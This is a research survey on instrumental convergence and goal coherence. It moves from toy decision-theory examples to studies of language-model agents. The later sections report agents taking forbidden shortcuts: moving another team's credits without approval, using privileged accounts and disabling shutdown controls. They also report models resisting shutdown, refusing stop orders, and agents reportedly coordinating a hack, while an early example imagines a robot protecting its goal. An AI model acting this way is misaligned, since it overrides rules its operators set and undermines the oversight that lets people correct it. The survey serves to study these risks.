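Suppose installing a spare battery today takes the robot as long as one delivery. On each of the next ten days, the battery lets the robot do an extra 0.4 units of whatever work it is doing that day, where one delivery is one unit. The robot rotates through its goals, one per day, and judges everything by the goal it has today.

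| The robot's goals | Days with today's goal, out of the next ten | Extra work towards today's goal | Installs the battery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 10 | 4.0 | Yes |
| Three goals in rotation | 3 | 1.2 | Yes |
| Five goals in rotation | 2 | 0.8 | No |

Rotating goals give a robot less reason to acquire resources that are slow to return the work spent on them, but make little difference to resources that return it the same day. If installing a battery takes 0.3 units of work and the battery adds 0.4 that day, the robot has a reason to install it whatever its goal is. The battery is still there the next day, when another goal may justify another piece of equipment. So a robot with rotating goals can accumulate resources steadily without planning to.

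The other two ways of judging the future give different results. If the robot judges each day by the goal it will have that day, it counts all ten days and installs the battery, however many goals it has over that time. If it considers only today, it never makes an investment that takes more than a day to become worthwhile, even if its goal is fixed.

Extra resources can harm an agent's present goal if its later goals conflict with it. Suppose the robot alternates between delivering parcels and keeping them in the depot, and on depot days every extra unit of work cancels one delivery. Over the next ten days, the battery adds two deliveries and cancels two. On a delivery day, the robot has no reason to install it, and might do better to hide the depot key before the goal changes. It would gain even more by stopping its goals from alternating. A robot that expects to work against its present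 goal tomorrow therefore has less reason to gather resources that the later goal can use, and more reason to protect its present goal.

### Plans that the agent will not keep

An agent with fixed goals can still expect to depart from its own plans because of how it weighs probabilities. In an invented example, an agent gives a guaranteed prize its full value but treats any probability p below 1 as 0.9p. It has a 25% chance of reaching a choice between a guaranteed prize of 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000, and otherwise gets nothing.

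| Plan | Value in advance | Value on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Take the sure prize | 0.9 × 0.25 × 3,000 = 675 | 3,000 |
| Gamble | 0.9 × 0.20 × 4,000 = 720 | 0.9 × 0.80 × 4,000 = 2,880 |

In advance, the agent prefers to gamble because neither plan offers certainty, but on arrival it prefers the sure prize. A sophisticated chooser, one that predicts its later choices, therefore values its situation at 675. If someone offers to remove the sure prize in exchange for reducing the top prize, it will accept a top prize as low as 3,750, since 0.9 × 0.20 × 3,750 is also 675. It will thus give up as much as 250 of the top prize to have fewer options.

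A resolute chooser, which sticks to its plan, wouldn't pay, because it can leave the sure prize available and gamble anyway. A naive chooser wouldn't pay either, because it expects to gamble, but it then takes the sure prize. So whether agents keep their options open depends both on what they want and on how they handle conflicts between their plans and their later preferences.

Information can be unwelcome for the same reason. Suppose the agent can either decide now what it would do at the choice, or first find out for free whether it will get there. If it decides now, it chooses the gamble, and its prospects are worth 720. If it finds out first, it takes the sure prize whenever it learns that it will get there, which makes its prospects worth only 675, so a sophisticated chooser would rather not find out. Good's theorem about free information doesn't cover this agent, because the agent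 doesn't maximise expected utility. Peter Wakker's 1988 paper *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* connected departures from expected utility with this kind of reluctance to learn.

The conflict occurs only if the sure prize is between 2,880 and 3,200. Below 2,880, the agent would gamble on arrival as well as in advance. Above 3,200, it would prefer the sure prize at both times, because 0.9 × 0.25 × 3,200 is 720, the gamble's value in advance. In either case, it would have no reason to remove an option or avoid the news. A new option is therefore harmless if it is clearly better or clearly worse than the gamble, but causes trouble if it is nearly as good in advance and slightly better on arrival.

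It also can't occur if the agent's goal can only succeed or fail, the agent knows the probabilities, and it always prefers a higher chance of success. Its overall chance of success is the sum, over the choices it might face, of the chance of reaching each choice multiplied by the chance of succeeding from there. Picking the option most likely to succeed at each choice therefore also gives the highest overall chance, so the agent's plans agree with its later preferences. The robot that only wants to deliver its parcel will check the bridge if the check is free, even if it counts each probability p as 0.9p, because it still values the 88% chance (0.792) above the 70% chance (0.63).

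When an agent's plans do conflict with its later preferences, it can even prefer to switch itself off. Suppose the sophisticated agent can set the gamble to run automatically, but can keep itself from cancelling it only by switching itself off for the afternoon. If it has nothing else to do that day, switching off is worth 720 and staying on is worth 675. It would prefer to become resolute, if it could, because it would then have the same prospects without having to switch off. This gives it an instrumental reason to change how it makes decisions, which an already resolute agent lacks.

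## What language-model agents show

Most of the agents discussed so far are hypothetical, but language models offer a way to check the arguments against real systems. Developers train a language model to predict text and then to follow instructions, and it becomes an agent when someone gives it tools, such as a computer's command line. Nobody builds these systems as strict maximisers, so any coherence they have, and any tendency to pursue convergent means, comes from their training.

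### Whether stated preferences fit one ranking

The best-known evidence that larger language models are more coherent comes from *Utility Engineering* by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models (18 open-source and 5 proprietary) to choose between them two at a time. They asked each question several times, with the options in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each option.

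They then looked for cycles in these preferences. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible answer patterns are cycles. The rate fell as models became more capable and was below 1% for the largest ones.

Mazeika and colleagues also fitted a utility function to each model's choices. Because the choices vary, the function gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

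Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] ÷ √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)]),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model chooses the better outcome 84% of the time. Functions of this kind predicted the choices of larger models more accurately.

These results concern rankings of definite outcomes, which are only part of coherence. To test for expected utility, the researchers asked models about lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared the utility of each lottery with the average utility of its outcomes. The difference was smaller in more capable models. This was also true when the models had to judge the probabilities themselves, as when the lottery was a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 and the outcomes were wins by particular candidates. The test therefore also bears on how models weigh likelihoods.

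The match is not quite a test of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, though. The theorem derives the size of a utility difference from preferences between gambles, whereas here it comes from how reliably a model picks one outcome over another. An agent that always made the same choice would provide no such scale, so the match is partly a finding about noise in the models' choices.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* repeated the fitting procedure in June 2026 with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, and four subjects: religion, animals, countries and policy. The fitted utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every model and subject. So the good fit to a single ranking isn't limited to the models of early 2025.

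A model may not act on its ranking of outcomes. The same study also used the rankings in behavioural experiments, and its subtitle reports a "utility-behavior gap". The 2025 data from Mazeika and colleagues already contained a milder version of this gap. When they asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility a little more than 60% of the time.

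A single ranking can also predict most choices and still be the wrong description. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (September 2026) found that models' choices are intransitive in ways that no single ranking can explain, and that a mixture of several rankings, each coherent in itself, often predicted held-out choices better. Suppose a model picks one of three rankings at random each time it answers: A over B over C, B over C over A, or C over A over B. It will then choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time, like the company board whose majority votes form a cycle. The noisy utility function above can't produce this pattern, because the outcome with the higher average utility always wins more than half the time.

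A model can show few preference cycles and still be better described by a mixture of rankings, if those rankings mostly agree. But a mixture leads to different predictions about instrumental behaviour than a single ranking does. A model that uses a new ranking for each question resembles the robot whose goals rotate from day to day, which has less reason to acquire anything that takes a long time to be worth the effort.

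### Order, wording and delay

Averaging over both orders of the options hides order bias. A model that always picks the first option averages out to an even split, which looks like indifference. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (June 2026) avoided this problem by checking whether each of 30 models chose the same option when a short-term and a long-term option swapped places. It classes an order bias as catastrophic if the model chooses the same option in fewer than 10% of such pairs. The study also placed the same choice in eight scenarios. Some models' preference for the long-term option shifted by more than 20 percentage points between scenarios, while other models' preference barely changed.

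Wording had a much larger effect in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026). In March 2026, this study gave 82 models two logically equivalent descriptions of a vote in which individual and group interests conflict, and each model answered each version 20 times. The models chose option B in 4.3% of answers to the version that emphasised the risk to the individual, and in 68.8% of answers to the version that used more cooperative language.

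No utility function over the results of the vote can explain such a shift, unless the models are close to indifferent. Counting the wording as part of the outcome would make almost any behaviour coherent, as with the twitching robot. A better defence is that a model trained to follow instructions may reasonably treat cooperative language as evidence that the user wants a cooperative answer. The model's goal is then stable, and its beliefs about the user have changed. Studies of this kind can't easily distinguish incoherence from a change in beliefs, so they are weaker evidence of incoherence than they seem from the figures.

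One result from Mazeika and colleagues fits less well with their general picture of growing coherence. When they asked models to choose between $1,000 now and other amounts one to 60 months later, GPT-4o discounted later money hyperbolically, as people tend to, and hyperbolic discounting described larger models better than smaller ones. A hyperbolic discounter might divide the value of money arriving in n months by 1 + 0.1n. It then prefers $1,000 now to $1,080 in a month, which is worth only $982 to it. But it prefers $1,080 in 13 months ($470) to $1,000 in 12 months ($455), and after 12 months it will prefer the $1,000. Such an agent can rank every option perfectly at each moment and still violate the assumption in Tarsney's proofs that it expects to keep the same utilities.

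Direct tests of the axioms also give mixed results. *Revealed Rationality* (August 2026) cites a test from the same year that found widespread violations of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but substantially fewer in models that reasoned more before answering. It also cites studies that built working Dutch books and money pumps against language models. Models are easier to exploit than people because anyone can ask them thousands of questions for little money to learn their preferences. This may strengthen the pressure towards coherence, at least for models that handle money.

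### How models choose between gambles

Researchers test whether models use probabilities at all by offering them gambles. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (October 2026) compared how often models chose a gamble over a sure amount of money when the gamble had the higher expected value and when it had the lower one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the gamble 83.5% of the time when it was better and 10.8% when it was worse. Llama 3.1 70B took it 73.0% and 21.2% of the time, and most of the other models followed expected value more closely than these two. Llama 4 Maverick hardly distinguished the cases (31.9% and 22.8%), and GPT-4o mini took the gamble 53.6% of the time even when it was worse.

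Most models preferred the sure amount to a gamble of equal expected value. This is consistent with maximising expected utility, since an agent may value each extra dollar less than the one before. But prospect theory best described the choices of eight of the nine models. Unlike people, the models showed little or no consistent loss aversion. Their estimated weight on losses ranged from 0.88 to 1.59 times the weight on gains, while Tversky and Kahneman's figure for people was 2.25. If the delivery robot had a loss weight in the models' range and human values for the other parameters, the worst wreck it would risk on the way to the charger would lose it between about 0.7 and 1.3 deliveries, compared with 0.45 under human loss aversion.

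A series of gambles in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) shows how researchers separate such effects. One option always gives a 30% chance of $40 and a 70% chance of $10. The other gives a 10% chance of a large prize and a 90% chance of $5, and the prize rises in steps from $68 to $1,700. An agent that maximises expected money switches to the second option once the large prize exceeds $145. An agent that values money in the same way but uses Tversky and Kahneman's probability weights for gains switches at about $83, because it overweights the 10% chance. An agent that values each extra dollar less than the last would switch later, so researchers can't infer the weights from the switching point in a single series. They need several series with different probabilities.

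The same August 2025 study replaced some of the percentages with verbal descriptions of likelihood, and reports in its subtitle that models' decisions are unstable under this kind of uncertainty. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (August 2025) found that how much risk models would take also depended on how a scenario was described, beyond whether the results were presented as gains or losses. It attributes this to models acquiring human biases along with human language. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (February 2026) tested 20 models and found that those trained to reason at length differed from ordinary conversational ones, so results for one kind may not apply to the other.

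Agents usually have to estimate probabilities themselves, and models do this less reliably than they choose between options with stated probabilities. *OptimismBench* (July 2026) tested whether the probabilities that five models gave in English followed two rules. The first is that the probability of two events both happening can't be higher than the probability of either one. The second is that a probability should move in the right direction as the factor that drives it gets stronger.

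Gemini Flash 3, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 never broke the rule about joint events, while Haiku 4.5 broke it 5% of the time and Mistral Large 10%. All five did much worse on the other rule. Their probabilities moved the wrong way in between 27.8% of cases (Mistral Large) and 33.3% (Gemini Flash 3 and Sonnet 4.6).

These reversals matter more for instrumental convergence. Like the delivery robot, an agent that wants only to succeed has to rank the probabilities correctly. Models mostly do this when a prompt states the numbers, but they may get the order wrong when they have to judge for themselves how much a change matters. With that mistake, even a robot that respects stochastic dominance can drive past the charger.

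### Systematic and random errors in long tasks

The studies so far mostly involve single answers. An agent that pursues resources or resists shutdown has to keep working towards something over many steps. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models' failures look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal or like accidents. They ran each model at least 30 times on the same question and split its error into two parts:

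error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its results differ from run to run. Suppose a robot always leaves a parcel 3 metres to the left of the door. Its average squared error is 9, all from bias. If it instead leaves the parcel 3 metres to the left half the time and 3 metres to the right the other half, the error is still 9, but all from variance. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it is 0 for the consistent robot and 1 for the erratic one.

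Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning or the number of actions they took. Longer tasks are usually harder, which could explain the rise, so they also compared attempts at the same task. Attempts with more reasoning or more actions than the median were markedly more incoherent but about as successful as the shorter ones.

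Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, were less incoherent on easy questions but more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models of various sizes to imitate a simple optimisation algorithm step by step. Bias fell faster than variance as model size increased, which suggests that the models learned the objective before they learned to pursue it consistently.

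Variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even as the model becomes more accurate and more consistent. If bias² falls from 8 to 0.2 while variance falls from 2 to 0.8, error-incoherence rises from 20% to 80%. Combining several attempts also reduces variance. Averaging E answers from o4-mini divided its variance by about E and left its bias unchanged. The researchers point out that an agent can't average over attempts in this way once it has sent an email or deleted a file.

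This result concerns a looser sense of coherence than the axioms define. The robot that breaks independence makes the same choices every time, so its behaviour has no variance. An agent that is indifferent between two routes may pick one at random and still satisfy the axioms. The measure also covers only final results, not the steps towards them. A model could fail at a long task in a different way each time but ask for more computing time in every attempt.

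Hägele and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect incoherence to persist: systems that act exactly as optimisers of a fixed objective are a vanishingly small part of all possible systems. But that is true of nearly any exact property, and training doesn't choose systems at random. They also argue, more usefully, that small errors accumulate over a long task unless something corrects them. How well newer agents correct their own errors is therefore better evidence of whether incoherence will persist than how rare perfect optimisers are. The models in the study date from 2025, and developers have since built agents that complete much longer tasks.

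### Shortcuts, access and shutdown

Some of the evidence for convergence again comes from stated preferences. Mazeika and colleagues asked models about situations that could lead to a good or a bad result, such as one with a 70% chance of the good result and one with a 20% chance. In larger models, the utility of each situation was closer to what the utilities of its possible results would imply, as expected if the models value the situations as means. The fit was poor when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, so a good fit wasn't automatic.

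Larger models also objected more to future changes in their own preferences, which matches Bostrom's claim that agents tend to protect their goals. But the models' liking for non-coercive power was moderate and didn't grow with size, and larger models disliked coercive power more. These results come from answers to questions, so at most they show that models regard some things as useful, not that they will pursue them.

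Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, measured behaviour instead. In May 2026 they gave ten models seven realistic office tasks on a computer, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, an agent had to keep a cloud service running on too small a budget, and could take credits from another team without the required approval. Other shortcuts included using an account with more privileges and disabling the controls that would shut a machine down. The researchers ran every task in eight versions, three times per model, for a total of 1,680 runs. Agents took the shortcut in 86 of them (5.1%).

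The next table gives the results by version. The counts for the basic version and the blocked procedure are published, and the others are calculated from the reported differences and the total.

| Version of the task | Shortcuts in 210 runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden (basic version) | 4 | 1.9% |
| Forbidden, with monitoring | 6 | 2.9% |
| Vague policy on the shortcut | 14 | 6.7% |
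| Forbidden, success is critical | 4 | 1.9% |
| Forbidden, success is critical, existential framing | 3 | 1.4% |
| Permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
| Forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

The comparison most relevant to convergence is between the two versions that permitted the shortcut. With the same permission in both, agents took the shortcut 17 times when it helped with the task and once when it didn't. A habit or a strong search prior alone wouldn't produce this difference, because it would lead agents to take useless shortcuts too. Removing the legitimate route had a large effect, but telling agents that success was critical had none.

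Even then, agents took the shortcut in fewer than one run in five. A strict maximiser that cared only about finishing would take any working shortcut it found. Some agents may not have found one, but others evidently gave weight to the rules. In one task, the official route was blocked and the budget was 500 credits short. GLM-5.1 moved the credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took a shortcut in any version. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro took one in 17.3% and 16.7% of their runs, and together accounted for two-thirds of all cases.

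Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that a step's usefulness for one task doesn't show that agents with very different final goals would all take it. They also note that some of the shortcuts in their study aren't on the traditional lists of convergent means. Resistance to shutdown is on those lists, but it has been hard to interpret in experiments.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, published in July 2025, re-examined a test in which earlier researchers had seen models resist shutdown. The DeepMind team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and concluded that the model was trying to complete what it took to be its main task. When they changed the prompt to make clear that allowing shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting.

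This counts against a general drive for self-preservation in that model, but not against instrumental reasoning. A model that mistakenly thinks the user wants it to put the task first has a reason to avoid being switched off before finishing, because staying on is a means to completing the task. The result does show that an instruction can remove the incentive, which is roughly Thorstad's point about the dog that drops its food when told to.

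Misreading explains the budget transfers and similar shortcuts less completely. An audit of the 86 cases found evidence in 83 that the agent deliberately took a shortcut to complete the task. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened the policy or another document that stated the limits, though it may not have understood them. In a follow-up with the two Gemini models on three tasks, agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official procedure was blocked. Adding a reminder of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did adding an approved way to report the problem.

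In *SysAdmin* (July 2026), Azarm, Wei and Nambiar found even lower rates. They put seven models in charge of a Linux computer for sequences of ten tasks and looked for actions that went beyond what a task required, such as a model giving itself extra access. Another language model judged the results of 2,800 tasks, 700 for each of four prompts. It flagged 14 tasks (2.0%) with the basic prompt, 7 (1.0%) when the prompt threatened to terminate any model that passed fewer than 70% of its tests, 15 (2.1%) when the prompt instead warned that someone would review the work for shortcuts, and 15 (2.1%) with both the threat and the warning. These counts are too small to show that the threat had any effect.

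Human reviewers rejected 11 of the 51 flagged cases, and some of the others may not reflect a wish for power either. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest corrected rate, 5.6%, partly because it saw a list of future tasks and took it as permission to start them without instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 60–70% of orders to abandon its work in a security emergency, and GPT-5.2 refused about 40%. Azarm and colleagues classed these refusals separately, as resistance to a change of goal. Both models had the correct security code but argued that the order might be fake. They kept working because they doubted the sender, and the transcripts don't show whether they would have stopped for an order they trusted.

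Opus 4.6 behaved more as the classic argument for self-preservation predicts. When its pass rate was just below the 70% threshold, it went back to repair earlier tasks, and its stated reason was to avoid termination. It never hid what it was doing or gave itself more access. Its users would also want failed tasks repaired, so the threat of termination gave it a reason to do something harmless.

Low rates in these tests may not carry over to longer work. In *SysAdmin*, judges flagged 1.0% of tasks that took five turns or fewer and 8.7% of those that took 16 to 20, although hallucination may explain some of the increase. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) covers a far more serious case, in which OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day hack of the AI company Hugging Face that July.
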